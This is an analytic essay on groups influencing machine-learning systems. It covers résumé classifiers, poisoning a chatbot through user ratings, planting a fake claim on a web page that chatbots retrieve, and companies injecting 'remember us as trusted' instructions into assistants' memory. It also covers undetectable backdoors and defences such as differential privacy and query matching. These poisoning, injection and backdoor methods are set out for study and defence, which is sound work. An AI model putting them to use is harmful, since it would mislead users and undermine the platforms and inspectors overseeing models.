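On the deployment route, a result can last after the method that produced it stops working. If the platform scores each résumé once and stores the label, an applicant may remain a "database administrator" after the platform replaces the model, even though the same wording no longer works for anyone else. On the training route, the dash keeps working for newcomers, and it can survive retraining if the members' altered résumés are still in the data. Further training on clean data may remove its effect only gradually, as happened with the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested.

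Waiting for results also makes it harder for a group to learn from its mistakes. Suppose the platform retrains every six months and a group needs four attempts to find a symbol that survives the platform's text processing. The search could take two years, while an applicant who can query the model could try four wordings in an afternoon. Members could test several symbols in the same training run, but then fewer résumés would contain each symbol.

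The platform can disable the dash without retraining, because the dash has to appear in new résumés as well as in the training data. If the platform deletes it from every new résumé, the association stays in the parameters but nobody can use it. This wouldn't work against a group that had erased the influence of graduation years, since its members' new résumés contain nothing unusual to delete.

The number of participants a group needs and the number of outsiders it affects can differ in other systems. On the deployment route, raising fares by logging out together takes many drivers and also affects those who stay logged in. On the training route, a planted dash has unusually little effect on outsiders, whereas Nightshade's poisoned pictures can change the result for anyone who asks the model for a picture of a dog.

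### Three channels between the routes

The résumé classifier can be changed only through its parameters or its input. Chatbots often have other components that affect their answers. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026), a survey of language-model agents, lists retrieval and persistent memory as separate capabilities. Retrieval lets the system look up outside documents while it answers, and persistent memory lets it keep information from one conversation for later ones. Some providers also train their models on users' ratings of answers.

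| Channel | Where the change is stored | Whose answers can change | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | The parameters, after the next update | Any user's | Further training, or a return to an earlier version |
| Web pages | The page itself, outside the model | Anyone whose question leads the system to the page | Editing, deleting or demoting the page |
| Stored memory | Notes in one user's account | That user's | Deleting the note |

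### Ratings that become training data

Someone who rates a chatbot's answer is using a finished model, but the rating may help to train the next version. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could use ratings to teach a model something false. They assumed that the provider periodically trains on user ratings. The attacker can choose the prompts and ratings, but the model writes all the answers.

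The attacker therefore has to get the model to produce the false statement before rating it up. Ideally, the model produces it about half the time, because the attacker has nothing to reward if it never does, and training has little left to change if it always does. GPT-5 produced the requested false statement in 43% of trials, so this step can work on a much stronger model than the ones the researchers trained.

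In their main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers. Of these, 200 had simulated attacker ratings and the rest came from a public dataset. One goal was to get the model to treat an invented animal called a wag as real. The model initially chose the false description on 5% of multiple-choice questions, and after training it did so on 51%. The figure reached 65% when the attacker's prompts also included the question about wags.

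Attackers limited to ratings still had much less effect. When the researchers wrote the 200 poisoned examples directly into the training data, the model chose the false description 97% of the time on multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of answers to open questions. With ratings alone, the model kept its original answer to open questions in every test with up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of them were poisoned. Getting the false description into 16% of open answers took 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000. Multiple-choice results greatly overstate how often users would encounter the false claim, because the false answer is already among the options.

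Insecure code was easier to produce. With 200 poisoned ratings out of 2,000, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its solutions to open coding tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that training can more easily make a model favour something it can already do than teach it a new fact.

The researchers also varied the amount of ordinary feedback. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones, the model chose a false financial headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poison. This is further evidence that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share. But on a service with millions of users, even 1% of all ratings would be a very large number, and the researchers didn't test poisoned feedback diluted nearly as much as it would be there.

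The result also depends on the training method. Most experiments used KTO, which learns from single answers that users rated up or down. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the reported effects were only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. The researchers call these effects comparable to KTO, but they are far smaller than 51% or 65%.

A platform might not notice such an attack, since the model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed. But commercial providers may filter ratings in ways the experiment didn't include. The researchers also mixed clean feedback into the same round of training and didn't test whether the false belief survived later rounds, so their claim that the change persists needs more evidence.

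One person could supply 200 ratings. As with poisoned documents, a group matters mainly if the provider limits how much each account can contribute.

### Web pages that a chatbot reads while answering

In early 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists in a hot dog eating contest he had made up. ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim within 24 hours, according to an interview with him in Scientific American, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Germain reports in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that Anthropic's Claude was not fooled.

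The answers almost certainly came from retrieval, although Schneier (2026) discussed the case under the title *Poisoning AI Training Data*. A day is very little time for a company to collect a new page, train a large model on it and release the result. The answers also changed after Germain edited the page. By 25 February, according to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, xAI's chatbot Grok was describing the page as deliberately fake. Grok could have drawn this from news coverage of the experiment, without any change to its parameters.

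Anyone who wants to know whether a chatbot has learned a claim or just looked it up can try several things:

- Ask the same model again with web search turned off. If the claim came from a page, it should disappear. The person asking should use a new account, because stored memory might also contain the claim.
- Change an invented detail on the page, such as the number of hot dogs, and ask again once the search engine has read the new version. If the answer changes too, the system is probably reading the page.
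- Compare the date of the page with the end of the model's training. A model can't have learned from a page that didn't exist yet.

Links are weaker evidence. Google's Gemini repeated the hot dog claim without naming its source, and Germain says in the interview with Scientific American that some AI answers link to pages that don't contain the information. A claim can also move from one category to the other if a company later includes the page in its training data. Deleting the page would then no longer be enough to remove the claim.

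One page was enough in this case partly because hardly anyone else had written about the subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's search data for the topic was a flat line. A rare topic helps a publisher for much the same reason a rare symbol helps a group on the training route.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take the title from Germain by publishing an article that put her in first place, but the AI answer still named him. He thinks the main reason was that several pages now mentioned his claim, including his own BBC article, which repeated it while explaining that it was false. If he is right, a group with many websites could succeed where one person fails, although one failed attempt doesn't establish this.

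Companies use the same technique on subjects that matter more. Germain says he found AI answers that relied on a company's fake study of a medical product. He also cites a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about the best product in a category drew on a blog post where a company ranked itself first. Some of those companies may have deserved first place, so the figure measures how often ChatGPT relied on biased sources, not how often its answers were wrong.

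A search company can undo this kind of influence without retraining its model by removing or demoting the page, but it has to find the page first. Ticong (2026), in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, reports that Google's spam policy now explicitly covers attempts to manipulate AI answers, which Google calls a clarification of existing rules. Germain had also published a page about invented traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the recording, Google's AI summary presented them as real.

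### Instructions stored in memory

A web page affects a later answer only if the system retrieves it again, but an instruction saved in an assistant's memory can affect later conversations without another visit to the page. The system stores the instruction as text and adds it to what the model reads, so the model's parameters don't change.

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to use this for advertising. Their websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, along with the request for a summary. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, mostly by examining links in email traffic. Some of the companies offered health or financial advice.

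These figures count attempts. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the buttons or how many later received different recommendations, and it says the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, its own assistant no longer responded to a technique that had worked earlier.

When the technique works, the company can get a result from one click, but only in that visitor's account. Each additional account requires its own successful click, and users who don't click are unaffected. Most assistants let users view and delete their stored memories, but users may not think to look, and a company can blame a biased recommendation on a preference that the user appears to have stated.

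A collective that changed only the memories of its own members' assistants would achieve little. If fans told their assistants to remember a singer as the best in the country, the assistants would recommend her only to people who already like her. To reach anyone else, the fans would have to plant instructions in other people's accounts, as these companies tried to do.

### Using one attack to prepare another

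Members of a group can also split the work between the routes, or pass information from one attack to another. In *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) examine when one attack makes another easier. For instance, an attacker who submits hundreds of altered pictures to find one that the model misclassifies normally throws away the model's answers to the rest. A second attacker could use those answers to build a copy of the model, so the two could share the cost of the queries.

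Poisoning can also help later attacks by adding unusual examples to the training data. Models tend to memorise such examples individually, which can make it easier to work out whether a particular record was in the data, or to find inputs that the model misclassifies. Duddu and colleagues predict that one attack will help a second if it increases something the second benefits from, but not if it increases something that hinders the second.

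They collected 28 papers in which poisoning affected a later attack and 12 in which one attack on a deployed model affected another. Their predictions agree with this earlier work, but that is weak support because they searched for papers in which one attack increased the success of another, which made them less likely to find cases where the first attack had no effect.

In one of their new experiments, attackers wanted to learn the proportions of men's and women's faces in a model's training data. They used models of their own to learn how such proportions affect a model's answers. With independently trained models, they could tell a 45% share from a 55% share 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they used copies extracted from the target's answers, they succeeded 98% or 99% of the time, even if the copies had a different architecture. A group could use similar information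 to plan its strategy, since erasing a feature requires knowing about the platform's data.

Members with different levels of access could also help one another. In another experiment, an attacker with access to a model's gradients reconstructed some of its training records and passed them to other attackers who were trying to learn about the data. In one test, their success at inferring the proportion of men and women in the data rose from 63% to 88%. The benefit was much smaller for identifying individual training records, and it shrank again when the attackers replaced too much of their own data with imperfect reconstructions.

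### Does poisoning make a model harder to copy?

Duddu and colleagues predicted that poisoning a model would hinder later attempts to extract it. The extracted copy learns from a limited number of the original's answers, so it may fail to reproduce how the original handles the unusual cases that poisoning adds.

They trained image classifiers on 25,000 small pictures from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The poisoned pictures contained a white patch that acted as a backdoor trigger. The researchers then submitted up to 25,000 other pictures to each classifier and trained a copy on its answers. They measured how often the copy classified clean test pictures correctly and how often it agreed with the original. The table gives some of the results with 25,000 queries.

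| Dataset | Poisoned share of training data | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy | Agreement between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 87.4% | 85.9% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 78.2% | 78.9% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 62.2% | 56.1% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 33.7% | 34.8% | 40.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 37.5% |

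As predicted, copies of poisoned models were less accurate and agreed less with their originals, except on CIFAR-10 with only 2,500 queries, where poisoning made no clear difference.

The experiment gives less support to the explanation. Poisoning nearly halved the accuracy of the original CIFAR-100 model, so even a perfect copy would have been much less accurate. The copies of poisoned models were slightly more accurate than the models they copied. Agreement between copy and original is a better measure of copying, but it may have fallen because a badly damaged model gives erratic answers that are hard to imitate. Most of the drop in agreement and most of the damage to the original came with the first 5% of poison. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need poison that adds unusual cases without reducing the original's accuracy so much.

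The amount of poison is also uncertain, because the paper gives rates of 0.05% to 0.2% in its description of the experiment but 5% to 20% in its results. The higher figures are more plausible, since 0.05% of 25,000 pictures is only about a dozen, and the lower figures may be fractions with a percent sign added by mistake. If the higher figures are right, even the smallest poisoned share was over ten times what the freelancers needed to plant their dash. A group could probably plant a signal at the freelancers' scale without making the model noticeably harder for its own members to copy, but this experiment didn't test that.

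### Choosing a route

Five freelancers who can download the platform's classifier should use the deployment route. They can compute better wording for their own résumés immediately, whereas five altered résumés among 25,000 would probably not affect what the classifier learns. They also don't need to extract a copy. As Duddu and colleagues point out, white-box access already provides what an attacker would otherwise have to get from someone who had copied the model. A group that knows only the architecture has less need for a copy than one that doesn't, but would still benefit from having one.

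If the five can only query the model, they can still look for better wording, but more slowly. If they can't query it at all, their best chance may be a system that lets one person make many contributions, such as a chatbot that reads web pages.

A large group without access is more likely to succeed through the training route, where its members can plant a signal in the data they supply. It can also influence some deployed systems by acting together, as couriers do when they decline orders. Both options depend on members following the plan, and the training route also depends on the platform using their data.

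For a large group with access, either route may work, and the choice depends partly on how many people will benefit. Suppose planting a symbol takes 125 members half an hour each, or about 63 hours, and rewording a résumé by trial and error takes each applicant two hours. Planting then saves time if more than 31 applicants use the symbol. But if the group can see the parameters, a program might reduce the rewording to five minutes per applicant, which raises the threshold to 750 applicants. If planting has only a 50% chance of working, both thresholds double.

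If members want to help people who have never heard of the group, they have to change what the model learns, even if every member could already get the right label for herself. An older freelancer who doesn't know about the campaign won't reword her résumé or add a symbol to it, so she can benefit only if the platform's model treats her ordinary résumé differently.

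## Does keeping the model secret protect it, and what other defences work?

A platform that wants to stop freelancers from influencing its classifier can start by telling them as little as possible about it. On the deployment route, secrecy makes their work slower and less precise. Tramèr and colleagues needed about 50 times as many queries to copy a linear model from labels as from exact scores. An input designed on a surrogate may also fail on the platform's own model. Secrecy does much less against a planted symbol, since freelancers don't need the model's parameters to choose one.

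Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Employees pass on tips, code leaks (as some of Twitter's did before the company published it), and people can sometimes copy a model using only its answers. A secret rule gives users a reason to investigate it together. In Germany, a data donation platform gathered samples from the public to reverse-engineer the formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, as Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) recount in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*. Their main point is that a platform can make more mistakes because its users don't know the rule.

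### How hiding a rule can cost the platform accuracy

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose users change their features to get the answer they want. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants. The scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and everyone with a score of 0 or more would repay. Applicants can raise their scores without becoming better borrowers, for instance by holding several credit cards. Each extra point costs them 1 and approval is worth 2, so they will raise their scores by up to two points.

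A bank that expects this sets its threshold at 2. If applicants know the threshold, everyone who would repay, and nobody else, can afford to reach it. The bank makes no mistakes, but many good borrowers have to pay for points that give the bank no new information.

If the bank hides the threshold, applicants have to guess it. The table assumes that they all make the same guess and raise their scores to exactly that level if they can. It shows the share of all applicants the bank misclassifies with its threshold raised to 2 and with it left at 0.

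| Applicants' guess | Threshold raised to 2 | Threshold left at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 too low | 48% (good borrowers denied) | 0% |
| 0.1 too low | 48% (good borrowers denied) | 0% |
| Exactly right | 0% | 48% (bad borrowers approved) |
| 0.1 too high | 4% (good borrowers denied) | 47% (bad borrowers approved) |
| 0.5 too high | 19% (good borrowers denied) | 43% (bad borrowers approved) |

Secrecy can help a bank that hasn't allowed for gaming, because bad borrowers who aim too low fall short of the threshold. It hurts a bank that has raised its threshold to allow for gaming, because good borrowers now also fall short if they aim too low. Ghalme and colleagues study the second kind of bank and call the increase in its error rate the price of opacity.

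A simulation of the raised threshold had each applicant guess the rule from a sample of other people's results. The damage was about 50 percentage points when applicants had only a few examples each. It settled at around 30 points once they had about 100, even though their guesses were very close by then, because a guess that is slightly too low does as much damage as one that is far too low. Real applicants who are unsure would probably aim a little higher than their best guess. The table shows that this would prevent most of the mistakes, so 30 points is a pessimistic figure.

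A more general result, which doesn't depend on bell curves, is that secrecy can correct only the mistakes the bank would have made with an open rule. Say the open bank is wrong about 5% of applicants, and secrecy changes its decision on 12%. At most 5 points of those changes can be corrections, so at least 7 are new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 2 points. In general, the price of opacity is positive whenever secrecy changes more than twice as many decisions as the open bank gets wrong. Ghalme and colleagues also prove that everyone whose result changes would have got a loan under the open rule but doesn't get one under the secret rule.

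They then used 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform, and simulated how applicants would alter six features, such as their available credit. The labels came from Prosper's own risk scores, so accuracy here means agreement with Prosper, not success at predicting repayment. When nobody altered anything, a simple classifier was 84% accurate. A classifier designed to allow for gaming did about as well against applicants who knew its rule. When applicants had to infer the rule from a few examples, its accuracy was about 9 points lower, and with 4,096 examples each it was still about 4 points lower.

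When the rule was secret and applicants had few examples to learn from, roughly half of the creditworthy ones missed out on a loan that they would have got under an open rule. Applicants with few contacts on the site were at a particular disadvantage because they saw fewer results. One applicant in the simulation would have got a loan with her true details, but the platform had refused all but one of her contacts, so she misjudged the rule, altered her details and was refused.

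Pooling results would have helped both the applicant and the platform, whose accuracy rose as applicants learned more about the classifier. A group that reverse-engineers a secret classifier can therefore help the platform, provided the platform has already accounted for gaming.

### Keeping only the current rule secret

Some institutions publish past rules but not the current one. For example, a university may announce last year's admission cutoffs and leave applicants to guess this year's. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, analyse a decision-maker who judges applicants one at a time and updates the rule along the way. Applicants respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule has γ times the weight of the one that followed it.

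In the worst case, this multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9, or by about k, the largest number of different true profiles that applicants can make look the same.

The factor k arises because the decision-maker learns less from its mistakes when the rule is secret. Under an open rule, applicants who can't reach an approved profile have no reason to change anything, so the decision-maker sees their true features when it wrongly rejects them. Applicants who don't know the rule may change their features anyway, and the decision-maker then knows only that the true profile was one of up to k possibilities.

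These are worst-case results for decision-makers that don't randomise, in a setting where some fixed rule would judge everyone correctly. They don't predict how many extra mistakes a real university would make. The same fixed rule would also work if applicants couldn't see it, so the extra mistakes come from having to learn a rule while keeping it secret.

A platform can also tell users part of the truth about its model. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that doing so can raise a classifier's accuracy even though it makes gaming easier. In the bank example, truthfully announcing that the threshold isn't below 2 would stop applicants from aiming too low, which is the worse mistake.

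### Explanations as partial access

Explainable AI develops ways to show why a model gave a particular answer. An explanation gives the person who receives it a form of grey-box access. If the platform tells a freelancer that "backup" added 0.5 to her database administrator score, she learns one of the toy classifier's parameters without an extra query. If it tells her only that using "backup" once more would have changed her label, she learns a change that works but not how much the word adds to her score.

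*Empowering Users Together*, a 2025 paper, connects explainable AI with algorithmic collective action. Explainable AI tends to focus on why a model makes a prediction, while work on collective action tends to focus on how users can influence it. Research on algorithmic recourse, which is about how someone can get a better decision, covers both but mostly considers one person at a time. The paper argues that explanations can improve a group's strategy, and that research on collective action can help designers produce explanations people can act on.

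If each explanation lists the three words that mattered most for one résumé, a single freelancer learns three words, while 500 freelancers from different trades could learn several hundred, even with many overlaps. A group on the training route could use explanations to check its progress. If the dash appears among the reasons for a label, the model has learned the association.

Members would still have to combine explanations carefully. If the model is a neural network, an explanation may hold only for résumés similar to the one it describes. The platform also decides how much each explanation includes, and a truthful list of three reasons can leave out a fourth that matters nearly as much. Advice that works for one person can also fail for a group. If recruiters see only the top ten candidates, a certificate that moves one freelancer into the top ten can't do the same for a thousand.

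### Limiting each record's influence

On the training route, platforms can use differential privacy, a method for protecting personal data that also restricts what contributors can do to a model. It limits how much the result of training can depend on any one record. Take two datasets that differ in a single record. For any set of possible results, the probabilities P and P′ under the two datasets must satisfy

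P ≤ e^ε · P′ + δ

The privacy budget, ε, sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values are stricter. The other parameter, δ, is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose that without one freelancer's résumé, the classifier would have a 10% chance of connecting the dash with database administrators. With ε = 1, adding her résumé can raise that chance to at most about 27%.

The guarantee weakens quickly for groups because the budget for k people becomes kε. Two freelancers could raise the chance to about 74%. For three, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it provides no guarantee. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* notes more generally that an algorithm robust to one person can still be open to influence from a group.

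The training method makes things harder for groups because it caps each record's gradient and adds random noise to the total. Suppose the cap is 1, a member's altered résumé has a gradient of size 5, and an ordinary résumé has one of size 0.8. The cap reduces the altered résumé's influence from about six times that of the ordinary résumé to 1.25 times. The noise then obscures part of the remaining influence.

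*Crowding Out The Noise* analyses the effect on a group that steers the parameters towards a target, θ*, at every step of training. Its limit on the remaining distance to θ* has two parts. The first shrinks with each step, as it does without privacy. The second comes from the noise and persists however long training lasts, although it is smaller for a larger group. Raising the cap lets more of the members' gradients through but also increases the noise.

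The experiments tested planting rather than steering. The researchers used résumés with the same dash every 20 words, two sets of pictures and a table of bank customers. They trained models without privacy and with six privacy budgets from 1 to 15, repeating each combination three times, and looked for the smallest group that succeeded almost completely. On all four datasets, stricter privacy required a larger group. This also held for other choices of the cap.

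This protection makes the model less accurate. According to *Crowding Out The Noise*, platforms can't use differential privacy to prevent significant influence by a group without making their models uncompetitive. Differential privacy therefore seems a poor choice for a platform that only wants to stop groups, but a platform that uses it to protect personal data also gets some resistance to groups. The paper warns that platforms could use privacy as a pretext for weakening collective action, though it reports no specific evidence that any has done so.

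Some privacy also helps members, because it makes it harder to tell from the finished model whether a particular person contributed. This might make them more willing to join. But a platform that trains this way still has the original résumés, so it can search them for the dash and see who used it.

### The choice of learning algorithm

A platform's choice of training method can also affect a group's chances, even when the platform makes it for other reasons. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a model can do well overall but badly on a small subgroup. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) aims for good performance on every subgroup, often by giving more weight to examples the model handles poorly. Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* that DRO can help small groups that plant a signal.

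They explain the result through a group's effective size, which is its share of the total weight in training instead of its share of the records. Suppose 100 of 10,000 freelancers are members, and the algorithm gives each of their résumés five times the normal weight. They then have 500 out of 10,400 units of weight, or 4.8%, although they are only 1% of the contributors. In experiments on synthetic data and pictures, DRO significantly increased the success of small groups.

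Large groups did worse under DRO than under ordinary training, probably because a model easily learns what a large group is teaching it. Its remaining errors are then mostly on outsiders' examples, and DRO gives those examples extra weight. A platform that adopts DRO to treat minorities better may therefore give small groups more influence than it intended, and large groups less.

Some DRO methods change the weights repeatedly and use a separate validation set to decide when to stop. With one such method, CVaR-DRO, the group's success depended heavily on its share of the validation set. A platform that lets contributors' altered records into its validation data may give them a second way to influence the model.

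Ben-Dov and colleagues also studied the tendency of gradient descent, the usual training method, to learn simple patterns and overlook complicated ones. A group can exploit what the model overlooks. Suppose outsiders' résumés contain strong evidence against the group's chosen label, but only in a complicated combination of features. An optimal classifier would use that evidence, but an ordinary network might never learn it. The researchers found that a group could do better against such a network than was possible against an optimal classifier. Poor learning can also hurt the group, as it did when Hardt and colleagues cut training short and the model missed the group's signal.

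### Recognising related queries

A group querying a deployed model will often submit many versions of the same input. The platform can keep a compact summary of each recent query, compare new queries with those summaries, and slow down or block an account that sends too many similar ones. It has to allow some repetition, since an honest freelancer may upload five drafts of her résumé in one evening.

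If 100 members send ten queries each, none of their accounts looks as unusual as one that sends 1,000. To notice the connection, the platform has to compare queries from different accounts, which produces more false alarms. Suppose two unrelated résumés look like versions of each other once in every 10 million comparisons. An account with 100 queries has only 4,950 pairs to compare, so a false match is very unlikely. A million queries from across the platform make about 500 billion pairs and produce around 50,000 false matches. The many real freelancers who use the same résumé template would add more.

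The platform can look for other connections between accounts, such as the network addresses and request metadata that Anthropic said it used. These clues are most useful against one operator with thousands of fake accounts. They are less useful against a real group, whose members have their own devices and their own reasons for using the service. But the members have to agree on a plan somewhere, and if they use a forum, the platform's staff may be able to read it.

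Comparing queries does not protect against planted data, and it is less useful against members who prepare their changes on a surrogate model and query the platform only a few times.

### Should groups give up trying to outwit platforms?

Bogdan Kulynych thinks defences like these give platforms a lasting advantage. Around 2020, he and others proposed Protective Optimization Technologies, a way for people outside a system to contest its decisions, partly with tools from adversarial machine learning. In a 2025 workshop talk, *Who Owns Robustness?*, he says the arms race "structurally favors the system owner". He recommends shifting this kind of technical work from evading systems to auditing them.

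In an arms race, the platform has advantages over the group. It can usually see the data, change the model and suspend accounts, while the group has to recruit people and explain each new plan to all of them. A company can use a tool like LightShed to remove the changes Nightshade makes to images. When couriers repeatedly refused orders, DoorDash hid part of large tips from them.

Kulynych's claim is about what happens after a platform responds, so the experiments on small groups don't contradict it. Hardt and colleagues conclude that groups "of exceedingly small fractional size can exert significant control" over a platform's learning algorithm, and Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's fans also succeeded with a tiny share of the playlists. But the platforms in these experiments trained on whatever they received and never tried to stop anyone, so the results show what a small group can achieve before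 the platform responds.

Some platforms may have little reason to respond. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Applications of algorithmic collective action* reports that the fans' strategy left recommendations of other songs largely unchanged. A streaming service might decide that stopping the fans isn't worth making its model less accurate. Kulynych's argument is more convincing where a group gains at the platform's expense, as when couriers try to raise their pay.

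Auditors use the same methods for a different purpose. A group that wants to evade a credit model searches for a change that will get an applicant approved. An auditor can run the same search to find out whether one exists. Kulynych gives the examples of a credit-scoring system that will deny an applicant no matter what she does, and a transplant risk model that won't give a patient priority no matter how ill he becomes.

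An auditor who has a linear scorer's weights can add up the largest possible gain from each feature an applicant can change. If the total would still leave her below the approval threshold, this proves that she has no way to be approved. An auditor who can only query the model can prove that a way exists by finding one change that gets her approved, but can't prove that none exists without knowing enough about the model to rule out the changes nobody tried. So an auditor may need more access than a group looking for one change that works.

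### What an inspector can't find

Even complete access to a model may not reveal everything its trainer did to it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this under standard cryptographic assumptions, namely that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. For example, a contractor hired to train a bank's credit model could keep a secret key that lets him change the model's decision on any application by altering the application slightly.

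How well he can hide this depends on the inspector's access and on the type of model:

- An inspector who can only submit queries can't tell the altered model from a clean one, whatever type of model it is. The method uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, the inspector has practically no chance of submitting an input that triggers the backdoor.
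- For models that learn from random features, full inspection doesn't help either. These models first apply randomly chosen transformations to the input. The inspector may see the architecture, the weights and the training data and still not detect the backdoor. The trainer doesn't even have to depart from the agreed algorithm or data, because control over the random numbers is enough.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built a backdoor of the second kind with ordinary scientific software, and their statistical tests found no detectable difference between the backdoored models and clean ones. These results show that the method is practical, but the claim that no other test would detect the backdoor still rests on the cryptographic assumption.

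Kulynych's audits are still useful if a model has such a backdoor, because an auditor can establish how the model treats ordinary applicants, including whether it leaves some of them with no way to be approved. But she can't rule out that someone with a key gets different treatment. For models with random features, the bank could reduce this risk by generating the random numbers itself.

Freelancers who supply only data are in a much weaker position than the contractor. They can't choose the random numbers or build a signature check into the model, and these proofs don't cover the associations that freelancers plant. Their dash also leaves evidence in the training data, where an inspector can look for an unusual character that appears repeatedly with the same label.

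Finding a planted signal through queries alone can still be difficult. An inspector could test each of the 30,522 tokens in DistilBERT's vocabulary as a possible trigger, but there are about 28 trillion three-token sequences. An inspector who wants to know whether a group has influenced a model should therefore ask for the training data as well as the parameters.
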